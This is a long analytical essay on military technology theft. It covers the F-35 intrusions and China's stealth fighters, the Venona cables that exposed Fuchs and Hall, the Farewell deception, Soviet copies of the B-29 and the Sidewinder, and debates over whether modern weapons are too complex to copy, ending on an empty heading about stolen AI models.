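The engines in China's stealth fighters suggest that it did not obtain a usable design package for an American engine, since its own fighters should have been the first to benefit. Outside analysts identified the engines on early J-20s as Russian AL-31s, which China already used in older fighters. The FC-31 prototype flew with two Russian RD-93s, an engine from the MiG-29 family. China moved its J-20s to the Chinese-built WS-10 several years after the first flight, and analysts reported test flights with the more powerful WS-15 only in 2023.

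The stolen engine data listed by the NSA would not have spared Chinese engineers this work. It concerned cooling and heat, which matter for hiding an aircraft from infrared sensors, and as far as the slide shows, it did not include instructions for making turbine blades. These blades spin in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. They survive because they are each grown as a single crystal and cooled by air flowing through fine internal channels. China had spent decades trying to master making them, with Russian engines to study.

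The J-20 has been in Chinese service since 2017, and by 2025 outside estimates put the fleet at about 300 or more. The J-20 took about six years and eight months to go from first flight to service, compared with eight years and three months for the F-22 and eight years and seven months for the F-35. A stolen test plan could have shortened that time by showing China which tests the Americans thought necessary. But the gap is weak evidence of time saved, because China does not publish its standard for declaring an aircraft ready, and the F-35's tests had to cover three versions.

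The FC-31 took much longer, although it looks more like the F-35. It began without a firm order from the Chinese air force, and its makers showed it to possible foreign buyers. A naval version flew in 2021. China exhibited the air force version, the J-35A, at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, and in September 2025 it announced that naval J-35s had taken off by catapult from the aircraft carrier *Fujian*. The J-35 flies with Chinese engines, and analysts expect a stronger one to follow. The J-35A made its public debut twelve years after the first FC-31, which does not suggest that stolen data saved much time. But the lack of an order probably explains more of the delay than any engineering problem, so the J-35 is weak evidence of how much the theft helped.

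### What officials, analysts and China say

American officials have mostly claimed that the thefts helped rivals, without saying by how much. On 19 June 2013 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of procurement, told a Senate hearing that he was confident that classified F-35 data was protected but "not at all confident" about the rest. He said the losses reduced "the costs and lead time of our adversaries to doing their own designs", according to Breaking Defense's *Top Official Admits F-35 Stealth Fighter Secrets Stolen* (2013). Kendall did not name China, and neither did the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel that listed compromised weapon designs the same year. An unnamed official, however, told ABC News that Chinese hackers were responsible.

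The Free Beacon reports that American intelligence agencies believe China used F-35 secrets to build the J-20. That is possible, but the agencies have not published their reasons. Given the timetable, the claim is more plausible for the J-20's sensors and later modifications than for its original design.

Independent analysts have tended to take a middle view. The Diplomat reports that experts have long seen the J-20 and the J-31 as partly influenced by the F-35. It also reports that most doubted the chairman of the Chinese company behind the J-31 when he boasted, of the F-35, that his aircraft would "finish it off in the sky". Influence can mean anything from studying a photograph to copying a stolen drawing, so experts who agree that the F-35 influenced these aircraft could still disagree about how much the theft contributed.

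China denies stealing the data. Two days after Der Spiegel published the slides, the foreign ministry spokesman Hong Lei dismissed the "so-called" evidence and called the accusations "completely unjustified". Fourteen months later, Su admitted in his plea that he had conspired with military officers, which makes the denial hard to accept. China can still say that its engineers designed the aircraft themselves, which may be largely true.

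The thefts probably saved Chinese designers some experiments and helped them decide what to aim for. They helped less with the J-20's outline and engines, and perhaps more with its sensors and testing. No one outside China can say how many years this saved. How long it took to put the stolen data to use is also unknown, as it is for the Tu-144.

### Using the data against the F-35

An enemy can also benefit from stolen data without building anything. Gorman and colleagues' sources worried in 2009 that the data would make it easier to defend against the F-35. Experts quoted by the Washington Post, in a passage reprinted by TheBlaze (2013), listed three benefits to China, starting with an immediate advantage in a conflict, followed by faster development and help for its industry.

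Small weaknesses in a stealth design matter because they let radar detect the aircraft from farther away. Detection distance varies with the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar. If a radar sees an ordinary fighter at 400 kilometres, it would see a stealth fighter that reflects one ten-thousandth as strongly at 40 kilometres. If stolen data revealed an angle from which the stealth fighter reflected 16 times more strongly, the same radar placed at that angle would see it at 80 kilometres, doubling the defender's warning distance.

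The radar data could help too. For radars built from identical modules, range grows roughly with the number of modules raised to the power of three-quarters, so a radar with a third more modules detects targets about 24% further away. An enemy who knew the number and type of modules in the F-35's radar could estimate how close its own aircraft might come before an F-35 detected them. Maps of the heat at the F-35's rear would similarly help the designer of an infrared missile decide what the missile should detect.

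Korstian's test plan would have been less useful for this. It described how Lockheed meant to measure the F-35's limits, and he finished it before any F-35 had flown, so it could not contain the results. The later edition the hackers found may have added some, but Korstian mentioned only pictures and formatting changes.

According to the NSA's list, hackers also took the schedules for refuelling American aircraft in flight over the Pacific. Fighters need tanker aircraft to cover those distances, and tankers are large and easy to see on radar. A defender who knew the schedules could attack the tankers and leave the F-35s short of fuel, without having to overcome the F-35's own defences. But schedules go out of date quickly, and commanders can change them once they know about the theft.

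At the 2013 hearing, senators asked Kendall whether the thefts had left the F-35 vulnerable. According to GMA Network, he replied that his main concern was losing the American lead in design and production. He may have meant it, since officials believed the classified data was safe. But he would have been unlikely to describe a weakness in the aircraft publicly, so his answer is poor evidence that it had none.

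The Americans can fix some weaknesses relatively quickly by changing software, radar signals and tactics on aircraft already in service. In 2023, Northrop Grumman announced a new radar for later F-35s, which will make the stolen module counts obsolete for those aircraft. But the F-35's shape is hard to change, so the aircraft will keep it for as long as it flies.

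## How long did the victims take to discover the theft?

In most of these cases the victim's investigators identified the thief within about ten years, but the public sometimes did not find out for another fifty. The table lists the two dates separately, with the time since the first theft in brackets.

| Case | First theft | First suspicion | Confirmation | Public disclosure | What gave the thief away |
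|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | August 1941 | August 1949 (8 years) | Confession, 27 January 1950 | February 1950 (8½ years) | Decrypted Soviet cables |
| Hall | October 1944 | 1949 (about 5 years) | His own admission, after 1995 | 1995 (about 51 years) | Decrypted Soviet cables |
| Koval | 1944 at the earliest | 1950s (roughly 10 years) | Russian award, 2007 | 2007 (about 63 years) | Unclear |
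| Seborer | About 1945 | 1955 (about 10 years) | KGB files, 2019 | 2019 (about 74 years) | A lawyer's talk with an FBI informant |
| Pavlov | 1962 at the earliest | By 1965 | 1965 | 1965 (3 years at most) | Plans he was carrying |
| Fabiew | 1962 at the earliest | Unclear | About 1977 (15 years) | By February 1978 (15 to 16 years) | Unclear |
| Frauenknecht | Autumn 1968 | September 1969 (1 year) | Confession, September 1969 | 26 September 1969 (1 year) | Reportedly, a box of plans |
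| Joint Strike Fighter | 2007 or earlier | 2007 to 2009 | Partial, April 2009 | April 2009 (about 2 years) | Traces on contractors' networks |
| Su Bin | October 2008 | Before mid-2014 | Guilty plea, March 2016 | July 2014 (5 years 9 months) | Hackers' servers and emails |

The median time from the first theft to its discovery is at most about six years for investigators and eight and a half for the public. Nine cases with several vague dates can't support much more than that. The first-theft dates are the earliest for which evidence survives, so the true intervals may be longer.

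American officials knew that the atomic project was leaking before they could name most of the spies. According to The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, the FBI found Oak Ridge notes in Arthur Adams's flat in 1944 and shadowed him closely. A tabloid named him after the war, but he still escaped to the Soviet Union.

### How Venona led to Fuchs

The US Army began studying encrypted Soviet cables on 1 February 1943, in the project it later called Venona. NSA's *Venona Story*, a history by Robert Benson, describes two layers of protection. A clerk replaced words with numbers from a codebook, then added random numbers from a one-time pad, a set of pages that only the sender and the receiver held. Nobody can break this encryption if each page is used only once. But the Soviet centre that made the pads apparently issued some pages twice.

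Suppose a clerk hides the code number 4120 by adding 7735 from the pad, digit by digit and without carrying, which gives 1855. Another clerk uses the same pad number to hide 2306, which gives 9031. An analyst who subtracts the second result from the first in the same way gets 2824, which is also the difference between 4120 and 2306, because the pad number cancels out. The analyst still has to work out which words the code numbers stand for, and this took years.

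Meredith Gardner, a language teacher turned codebreaker, first read parts of KGB messages in the summer of 1946. That December he found that a 1944 message listed the Manhattan Project's leading scientists. The army cautiously told the FBI about this success in 1947, and from October 1948 the FBI agent Robert Lamphere worked with Gardner full time.

The cables that exposed Fuchs date from 15 June to 14 November 1944, according to the Armed Forces Security Agency, NSA's predecessor (AFSA, 1950). Fuchs was unlucky to be working through New York that year, because codebreakers could eventually read 49% of the KGB's 1944 messages from New York to Moscow, but only 15% from 1943 and 1.8% from 1942. The messages gave only code names, so the FBI and British intelligence had to look for a scientist whose movements matched those in the messages. By August 1949 they had settled on Fuchs.

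Investigators could not use the cables against Fuchs. William Skardon of MI5, the British security service, spent months winning his confidence and confronted him in December. Fuchs denied everything, then confessed a month later, according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*. A court sentenced him to fourteen years on 1 March 1950. The National Archives, in its summary of the MI5 files, attributes the conviction solely to his confession, since the investigation had found no evidence of spying. If he had kept denying it, he might have been no easier to prosecute than Hall.

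### Why nobody charged Hall

Hall was easier to identify because a KGB message gave his real name before he had a code name. The FBI opened its inquiry in April 1950 and questioned him and his courier, Saville Sax, separately for three hours in March 1951. Hall denied ever passing secrets to anyone. The FBI stopped tapping his phone and reading his mail in February 1952.

The usual explanation is that prosecutors had nothing they could show a jury. According to NSA's *A Highly Controversial Case of Espionage* (2018), the FBI received the decrypts on condition that it use them only to start investigations and never in court. NSA also warned in an internal history (NSA, 1995) that a name in the decrypts was not certain proof of secret work for the Soviets.

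The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal* rejects this explanation, mainly because the government convicted the Rosenbergs without revealing the cables. It adds that the Soviets already knew about the codebreaking from William Weisband, a KGB agent who worked among the codebreakers, so there was little left to protect. The article suggests instead that the Air Force shielded Hall because his brother Edward was designing its rocket engines. The Air Force promoted Edward within weeks of his FBI interview.

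The comparison with the Rosenbergs is weak because Greenglass and Gold confessed and testified against them, while nobody testified against Hall. His brother Edward's promotion is suggestive, but no known document records the Air Force asking the FBI to stop. The usual explanation is enough, though the Air Force's interest in Edward may have made the decision easier.

### Tips, accidents and lookalikes

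Defectors sometimes exposed a theft within months. Nunn May handed over his uranium samples in August 1945. The next month Igor Gouzenko, a GRU code clerk, defected in Ottawa, and by early 1946 Nunn May had confessed. But such discoveries depend on someone with access deciding to talk. Mitrokhin, whose notes contained the claims about the Concorde spy Ace, did not reach Britain until 1992. Calder Walton named the spy in 2023, 56 years after he was reportedly recruited.

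Seborer's exposure also began with a tip. The FBI had the lawyer Isidore Needleman's account in 1955 but kept it secret for decades to protect its informant, so historians had to wait until the files became available.

The police apparently caught Frauenknecht by chance. In popular accounts, a warehouse owner found a box of plans that the Israelis' driver had left behind, and called the police. Reports from the week of the arrest don't mention the box, so the story may have been embellished. The police arrested him on 23 September 1969, and the attorney general announced the charges three days later. Switzerland then expelled the Israeli military attaché, Colonel Zvi Alon, in an order that also linked his predecessor to the case, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency.

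No victim in the nine cases first learned of the theft by seeing a copy fly or explode. The Americans learned from the Soviet test of August 1949 that the Soviet Union had a bomb, but not who had helped. By then the codebreakers were close to identifying Fuchs.

An aircraft's resemblance to another design can raise suspicion of theft, as the Tu-144's did for the apprentice John Britton, but it appears late and is weak evidence. Sandboxx's *The man who stole America's stealth fighter secrets for China* treats the J-20's changes between 2011 and 2014 as a sign that Su's data was in use, though it attributes some of them to published Chinese research.

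### What computer forensics could and could not show

Investigators could tell roughly how much data the Joint Strike Fighter thieves had taken, but not which files, because the thieves had encrypted it. Network records typically show which computers sent data, when, how much and to which address. To read the data itself, an investigator needs a copy of the traffic and, if it was encrypted, the key.

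The investigators could still list the computers the intruders had reached and the files stored on them. That list gives an upper limit on the loss, but the actual loss may be far smaller. Engineers who want to repair the damage then have to either assume the thief has everything on the list and redesign every part, which would cost too much, or guess which parts matter.

The best evidence in the Su Bin case was the hackers' own emails, which had some of the stolen documents attached. The hackers had disguised where the attack came from by using "hop points", computers in other countries that they had broken into or bought, but the FBI traced the group and obtained the emails.

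The emails led to an arrest only years later. Security Affairs' *Chinese hacker sentenced* places the intrusion at Boeing between 14 January and 20 March 2010. Canadian police arrested Su in July 2014, and in February 2016 he consented to go to the United States, according to Dark Reading's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty In US Defense Contractor Hacking Case*. Sandboxx calls the newspaper reports of 2009 the beginning of the end for Su's group, which is hard to believe because the group continued for almost five more years and had the F-35 test plan in 2012.

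### Did discovery come in time?

The United States and Britain discovered the theft of the atomic bomb design too late to stop it. Their intelligence services settled on Fuchs as the suspect in the same month as the first Soviet test. He had already stopped spying by then, having last handed over information in February or March 1949, according to the signed statement in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*. Hall, Koval and Seborer had left Los Alamos and the other wartime sites years before anyone identified them. Fuchs's arrest mostly affected relations between the two countries. History of Government's *What's the Context* (2020) describes it as a shock to Anglo-American atomic cooperation, which American reluctance to share had already strained.

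France caught Pavlov more than three years before the Tu-144 first flew, early enough to tighten security at Toulouse. But if Fabiew was already supplying the GRU by then, he continued for another twelve years, so catching Pavlov did not stop the theft. Fabiew was arrested more than eight years after the first flight.

Discovering a theft early may not help. Police arrested Frauenknecht about 20 months before the Israeli air force received its first Nesher, but they could only stop further deliveries. Israel kept using the 200,000 documents it already had.

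The fighter intrusions became public 21 months before the J-20's first flight in January 2011 and three and a half years before the FC-31's. This gave Lockheed some warning, but because of the encryption it was unsure what to change, and the F-35's shape was already fixed. Su was arrested 21 months after the FC-31 first flew. The J-20 was still about three years from entering service, so the arrest may have cut off material for later versions.

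An owner who learns of a theft can close the leak and change the design, but can also keep quiet and mislead the thief, as the United States did in the early 1980s.

### The Farewell case

Vladimir Vetrov was a KGB officer and engineer who evaluated technology the KGB stole from the West. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) traces his treason to 1970, when he crashed his car while drunk during a posting to Paris, and a French electronics executive with ties to French counter-intelligence helped him hide it. A decade later, back in Moscow and disillusioned, Vetrov contacted the same man and offered to spy. The French gave him the code name Farewell, and he supplied about 4,000 pages from spring 1981 to February 1982.

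The American side of the story comes mainly from Weiss, who proposed the response. In *Duping the Soviets*, he recalls that he and a few other officials had suspected a large Soviet programme since the early 1970s, but intelligence managers kept telling them there was no evidence. Confirmation came in July 1981, when President Mitterrand told President Reagan about Vetrov, eleven years after the KGB had set up the directorate responsible. Vetrov's papers named more than 200 officers who were collecting technology in the West and gave over 100 leads to their agents. They also listed what the KGB had obtained, which was about two-thirds to three-quarters of what it wanted, and what it was still looking for.

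In January 1982 Weiss suggested to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the Americans supply the missing items themselves, with hidden faults. Weiss expected this to work even if the KGB found out, because Soviet engineers would then distrust everything their spies had brought them. By his account, altered computer chips went into Soviet military equipment, and false plans disrupted a chemical plant and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information on stealth aircraft, tactical aircraft and space defence.

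Weiss says the Soviets never detected the programme, but he had reason to judge it favourably. Oleson reports that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, warned the KGB that the Americans might be feeding it shuttle data. Some of the claimed successes also look doubtful. The Soviet space shuttle, which Weiss describes as a rejected American design, flew once, without a crew, in November 1988 and landed safely, although Oleson says it never flew.

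The expulsions are better established. Weiss writes that about 200 Soviet officers and their sources had to leave or lost their cover, and Oleson counts 47 expulsions from France alone. Vetrov's papers also exposed Manfred Rotsch, head of planning at the West German aircraft company MBB, who had given the Soviets specifications of the Tornado fighter.

The most famous part of the story is disputed. Thomas Reed, a former White House official, wrote in a 2004 memoir that the CIA had altered pipeline control software that the KGB was stealing from a Canadian company. He said that in 1982 the software raised the pressure in a Siberian gas pipeline until it blew up. William Safire spread the story in a column that the Taipei Times (2004) also printed. Weiss's own article mentions flawed turbines on a pipeline but no software or explosion.

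Oleson tells the story of the pipeline explosion as fact and puts the doubts in his notes. The suggested dates run from April to the end of October 1982. The scholar Thomas Rid found no press reports from that year to confirm it, and a former KGB officer has denied it. Weiss made his proposal in January, and in Reed's account the software ran normally for four or five months before it failed. That rules out an explosion in April, and one in June would have required the program to be stolen, altered and installed within weeks. A pipeline may well have exploded, since Soviet pipelines often did, but the evidence that the CIA caused it is poor.

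To deceive a thief this way, the owner must know what he wants and which channels he uses, and he must not know that the owner knows. The Americans met all three conditions, which the other victims mostly lacked. Lockheed met none of them after the encrypted thefts. The Swiss had Frauenknecht's channel, but gave it up when they arrested him in public. The owner also has to leave the spies at work during the deception, and they may steal something genuine in the meantime. The Americans postponed the expulsions until the false material was on its way.

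### The thefts missing from the table

The table leaves out undiscovered thefts, so it probably understates how long discovery usually takes. Suppose a country suffers ten thefts in one year, and investigators uncover five after 10 years and the other five after 60. A historian who lists the known cases 20 years after the thefts will find five, with an average of 10 years to discovery, although the average for all ten is 35.

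The table leaves out thefts that no one has discovered, which biases the intervals for recent cases most. A theft from 2007 can't have taken more than 19 years to discover, while one from 1944 can have taken more than 80. The short intervals for the F-35 and Su Bin are therefore poor evidence that computer intrusions are discovered faster than human spies. A similar table of the atomic spies made in 1964 would have left out Hall, Koval and Seborer, and its longest interval would have been about eight years.

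Officials have been overconfident about this before. In August 1950 AFSA claimed that the FBI had identified and arrested all the major figures in the atomic spy ring. At the time, Hall was free in Chicago, though the FBI had been investigating him for four months, and neither Koval nor Seborer was under arrest. The NSA still cannot identify "Pers", the code name in the Venona cables for a source on the bomb whom it considers important.

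## What decided how quickly a stolen design became a working machine?

Most victims learned of a theft too late to stop the thief from using it, so the pace depended mainly on what the thief's engineers could do with the material. The table shows how long each design took to come into use after the most important documents arrived. It also includes two American weapons that Soviet engineers copied from complete examples, the B-29 bomber and the Sidewinder, a small missile that steers towards the heat of an enemy aircraft. Both were already in service, and the Soviet Union obtained the examples by luck, not through spies. These cases show which delays remain when engineers have the whole machine and so know that it is genuine and that it works.

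| Machine | What the copyists had, and from when | First test or flight | Time to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet copy of the American atomic bomb | Fuchs's description, June 1945 | 29 August 1949 | 4 years 2 months |
| Classical Super | Fuchs's outline, September 1945 | None | Never used |
| Soviet two-stage hydrogen bomb | Fuchs's idea for using radiation, March 1948 | 22 November 1955 | 7 years 8 months, if the designers used it |
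| Tu-144 | Concorde documents, from the 1960s | 31 December 1968 | Unknown |
| Nesher | Swiss engine plans, autumn 1968 | By May 1971, if Israel had made the engine | At most about 2 years 7 months |
| J-20 and FC-31 | F-35 files, 2007 or earlier | January 2011 and October 2012 | Unknown |
| Tu-4, the copy of the B-29 | A complete B-29, July 1944 | 19 May 1947 | 2 years 10 months |
| K-13, the copy of the Sidewinder | A complete missile, September 1958 | In limited service in 1960 | About 2 years |

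The engineers who had complete machines to copy were quicker than those who copied the atomic bomb from documents. The comparison is rough because the bomb, unlike a bomber, required making plutonium first.

### A complete bomber to copy

The United States ignored a Soviet request for 120 B-29 bombers. Then, on 29 July 1944, a damaged B-29 landed at Vladivostok after a raid on Japanese-held Manchuria. Two more landed in the area and a fourth crashed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). The Soviet Union was neutral towards Japan, so it interned the crews. It later let them leave but kept the aircraft. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 exactly within two years. Tupolev's own bomber was behind schedule and lacked essential navigation and bombing equipment.

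Tupolev's staff took one aircraft apart, kept one as a reference and flew the third. They weighed, measured and photographed every piece and analysed its material, and draughtsmen turned the results into about 105,000 drawings. Because they were copying finished aircraft, they avoided the doubts that come with stolen papers, but they had to write the design package themselves.

An engineer also learns less from a part than from its drawing. If he measures a hole at 10.02 millimetres, he can't know whether the designer required exactly that size or allowed anything from 9.95 to 10.05. Having several B-29s helped because the team could compare the same part on each aircraft. But the four weren't identical, and only one had de-icing boots, rubber strips that break ice off the wings, according to Mike's Research's *Soviet Tupolev Tu-4 Bomber* (2023).

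According to the same history, the B-29's aluminium skin was a sixteenth of an inch thick, or 1.5875 millimetres, a size Soviet mills did not produce. If a factory could choose only between sheets of 1.5 and 1.8 millimetres, the thicker sheet would weigh 13% more. The thinner one would be 5.5% too thin and about 16% less stiff, because stiffness in bending varies with the cube of thickness. Tupolev's engineers therefore had to work out the strength each part needed, and they used sheets between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres thick. The Soviets also lowered their official strength margins to avoid redesigning more of the aircraft. The prototype weighed only 340 kilograms more than a B-29, or about 1%.

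Soviet chemists had trouble reproducing the B-29's plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants. The guns were harder still to copy. The crew sat in pressurised compartments, which ruled out large openings for guns, so electric computers aimed them by remote control, using switches and other parts that Soviet industry had never made. Hundreds of factories worked on the copy, and some suppliers lobbied to use their own products. Tupolev mostly refused, because changing one part could force changes to the parts around it. He also knew that Beria might treat any change as treason, and he had already spent years as a prisoner on an absurd charge of selling a design to Germany.

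The first Tu-4 left a factory in Kazan in February 1947 and flew on 19 May, 23 months after Stalin's order. A passenger version, the Tu-70, had flown six months earlier. When three Tu-4s flew over Moscow that August, Western observers hoped they were the interned B-29s, until the Tu-70 appeared too.

The work was fast, but workers in Kazan put in 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week, and the programme cost more than any earlier Soviet aviation project. Air & Space Forces Magazine argues that without it the Soviet Union could not have delivered its atomic bombs for many years. A Tu-4 did drop the first Soviet atomic bomb released from an aircraft, in October 1951. The "many years" estimate is harder to check, because Tupolev would presumably have continued with his own bomber otherwise.

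### The Sidewinder

The Sidewinder was easier to copy because it was small and had far fewer parts. In September 1958 one hit a Chinese MiG-17 over the Taiwan Strait without exploding, and China passed the missile to the Soviet Union. We Are The Mighty's *The Best Cold War Communist Military Technology Was All Stolen* dates the hit to the 28th. Soviet engineers had their copy, the K-13, in limited service by 1960, according to Amusing Planet's *How The Soviets Stole And Copied The American Sidewinder Missile* (2024).

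Soviet engineers learned most from the Sidewinder's nose, where a free-running gyroscope kept the heat sensor steady in much less space than their own designs needed. The missile's steering and its method of staying stable in flight were also better than theirs. Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, an engineer on the team, called the Sidewinder "a university offering a course in missile construction technology". His team could appreciate these solutions because it had been working on the same problems. Copying the missile also improved the engineers' later designs, a benefit that the time taken to put the copy into use does not measure.

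### Materials, factories and engines

A stolen design saves no time if the thief is waiting for something else. Plutonium production limited the pace of the first Soviet atomic bomb, and better drawings could not have made the reactor run faster. The Tu-4 also needed materials that were new to Soviet factories, but it did not have to wait for an entire industry to produce a few kilograms of a new metal.

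A thief can understand a design and still lack the tools to build it. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) gives the example of American submarine propellers, which make very little noise. The Soviet Union learned how to make them with help from the spy ring of John Walker, an American sailor. But making them required computer-controlled milling machines, and Soviet machines were not accurate enough. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviets suitable machines, in breach of Western export controls.

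Engines did more than any other part to set the pace of the aircraft projects. Soviet factories had built American Wright engines under licence for years, so Tupolev could use a Soviet engine, the ASh-73TK, instead of copying the B-29's. According to *An American in Moscow*, an article by the Canadian museum group Ingenium, the ASh-73TK's cylinders resembled those of a licensed American engine. The Soviets did copy the B-29's turbocompressor, which feeds the engine extra air at high altitude, and its engine's heat-resistant bearings, according to FAS. The ASh-73TK worked, though it suffered from fires, as the American engine had.

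Israel solved the same problem by buying the Swiss tooling instructions for the Atar engine. The Tu-144's designers had no engine that burned little enough fuel, and China's stealth fighters first flew with Russian engines. In both cases, documents about the rest of the aircraft could not have made up for the lack of a suitable engine.

### Skills that the papers left out

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) explain the slow progress differently in an article on tacit knowledge, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*. They argue that even a thief with the materials and machines has to rediscover skills that nobody wrote down. Their first example is Los Alamos, whose future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought in May 1942 that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. Within three years of its founding, the laboratory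 had a technical staff of around 3,000, largely because practical work such as shaping explosives without cracks or bubbles was so difficult.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who said a newcomer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One had tried to write a secret textbook of the craft but gave up because it was "too dynamic". Many of the designers were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them reason to stress their own judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but add that designers who favoured a ban also believed in tacit knowledge.

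Britain took five years to copy the Nagasaki bomb, longer than the original had taken, even though more than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They began in 1947 and wrote a manual from memory. Fuchs, who had excellent recall, was the most useful contributor. They still did not know how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't corrode. Their explosive lenses shrank unevenly in the moulds, and they filled the gaps with PVC adhesive tape. In the summer of 1952, a few months before the first test, trials finally reassured them that the gaps would not ruin the implosion. By then they had changed the design twice.

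The evidence from Pakistan is similar but less certain. American officials said that China had given it a detailed, tested bomb design and that the Pakistanis still needed several years to master implosion.

These durations don't measure tacit knowledge alone, as MacKenzie and Spinardi admit, because every country was also producing its own uranium or plutonium. The exception is Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which opened in September 1952. It had access to the national stock of both metals and to documents from Los Alamos, but few of its staff had designed a bomb. Its first two bombs fizzled in 1953, the first so badly that it left its tower standing. Its first success came in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened. That delay seems to show the effect of skill alone, but Livermore was deliberately trying new designs instead of copying old ones, so we can't tell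 how quickly it would have made a copy.

They report that the first tests of all the later nuclear states apparently succeeded, which counts against their own argument. North Korea's first test in 2006, which most outside experts consider a partial failure, is a later exception. If these skills could be learned only from a colleague, Soviet and Chinese teams with no veteran of an earlier programme should have failed more often. Instead they worked the skills out for themselves. Three of the four countries that developed a hydrogen bomb after the United States also went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than it had, which suggests that tacit skill matters less at that stage. A modern state can also buy precise machine tools and computer programs that replace some of what earlier teams learned by hand.

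Later writers have tended to treat tacit knowledge as one cause among several. Dennis, for example, calls it a "less apparent component" of a weapons programme. Physics Today asks where states such as Iran found their nuclear workforce if they were not hiring former Soviet weapons designers. They may have trained their own people, which takes time but does not need a defector. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of their argument, Mackenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. The need for tacit knowledge therefore explains delays of a few years fairly well, but it is a much weaker reason to think a determined state would fail.

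### Checking the data, and designs that changed

Checking stolen papers takes a large staff. According to Khariton, Fuchs's information "did not lessen substantially" the amount of experimental work. Khariton first asked for 70 people for the bomb laboratory, and officials wondered why he wanted so many, but he needed many times that number.

Checking the stolen documents probably did not delay the Soviet test, because the designers finished before the plutonium was ready. It would burden a small team more, since the same engineers would have to check the documents and build the machine. The Tu-4 team avoided most of this work because test pilots could fly a B-29 to learn how it performed, and engineers could check doubtful measurements against the reference aircraft.

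A design still in development can also change after the theft, as the American hydrogen bomb did while Soviet physicists were still studying the classical Super, an earlier design. Copying an aircraft already in service avoids this problem, but the copy may be out of date by the time it enters service. The Soviet air force had more than 270 Tu-4s, its copy of the American B-29, by 1950. In 1951 Soviet-built jets were shooting down B-29s over Korea, and the Tu-4 would have been as vulnerable to American fighters.

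### Are modern weapons too complex to copy?

Andrea Gilli, then at the NATO Defense College, and Mauro Gilli, at a Swiss university, think stealing designs is much less useful than it used to be. They argue that around 1900 a rising power could copy the best foreign weapons with ordinary factories and enough money. Germany soon caught up with British battleships, and by 1913 Japan had two that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. Now a thief needs the laboratories, test sites, trained workers and accumulated knowledge that let a country use an outsider's ideas. Economists call this absorptive capacity, and factories that make cars or phones provide little of it.

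Gilli and Gilli blame complexity. They estimate that a combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. If any part could interfere with any other, 300 parts would make about 45,000 possible pairs, and 300,000 parts about 45 billion. Most parts of a fighter never affect one another, so the real number is far smaller, but it still grows faster than the number of parts. The margins for error have also shrunk. On a stealth aircraft, three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make it easier to detect by radar. Gilli and Gilli quote the former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". A stolen drawing may show where the screws go, but it does not train the people who fit them.

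The Tu-4 only partly fits the Gillis' account. The B-29 already had many thousands of parts, and the Soviets copied it in less than two years, so complexity at that level did not stop them. It did make copying very expensive, so imitation was harder in the past than the Gillis suggest.

Japan's F-2 fighter supports their argument better. Japan based it on the F-16 with American cooperation, and had legal access to far more than most spies could steal. The F-2 was still no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much, although building only about a hundred would have raised the price of each.

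Their main modern example is the J-20, which they treat as a struggling attempt to imitate the F-22. China had money, access to global suppliers and a large hacking effort, and still did not match the American aircraft. They wrote in The Washington Post that policymakers "needn't be quite so worried" about Chinese theft. But nobody has shown that Chinese engineers tried to copy the F-22, and the J-20's canards, which the F-22 lacks, suggest that they did not. The case is good evidence that theft did not make China equal to the United States, but it can't show how much slower China would have been without it.

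The political scientist Robert Farley objected in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) that the law also slows copying. Export controls, patents and nonproliferation treaties keep tools and knowledge from rivals, and governments would not need the treaties if the technology were hard enough to copy. He also thought the Gillis had paid too little attention to the arms trade. The case of the submarine propellers supports him, since the Soviets got the machines to make them when a company broke export rules.

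Farley also pointed out that China, though behind the United States in stealth, was ahead of everyone else. The Gillis, who ask whether China has caught up with the United States, addressed this objection in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). Farley's comparison with other countries is more useful for measuring time saved, because a thief can save years and still be behind the owner. But it doesn't show that theft put China ahead of those countries, since China also spent more on fighters than most of them.

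The Gillis criticised the political scientist Michael Horowitz, among others, for assuming that military hardware is easy to copy. Horowitz had written that weapons could become more "lootable" as they relied more on commercial technology. He and Shahryar Pasandideh replied to the article in the same journal, and the Gillis responded (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, *Correspondence*, 2019). The two positions may apply to different weapons. A small drone consists largely of parts anyone can buy, while a fighter engine depends on metalworking that only a few companies have mastered.

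### When a theft saved years

A theft could save years only if design was the slowest part of the work, the stolen design was sound, and the thief could make or buy everything in it. The Swiss engine plans came closest to meeting all three conditions, though the two to four years they might have saved is an upper limit. The atomic bomb design was also sound, but producing the plutonium was slow, so the theft probably saved eight to twenty months.

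Thefts saved little time when the idea was wrong, as with the classical Super, or when the thief could not make a vital part, as with the Tu-144's engine. They may also have saved little when the thief's engineers had already settled their own design, as was probably the case with the J-20's outline when the F-35 files arrived.

Stolen plans are probably most useful to a team that can build a machine but can't yet design one. Israel's aircraft industry was in that position in 1968. A country with weak industry can't use what it steals, and one with excellent designers would soon have managed without it, as Khariton's team nearly did.

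## Who compares stolen AI models with stolen weapon designs, and what is known to have been stolen?

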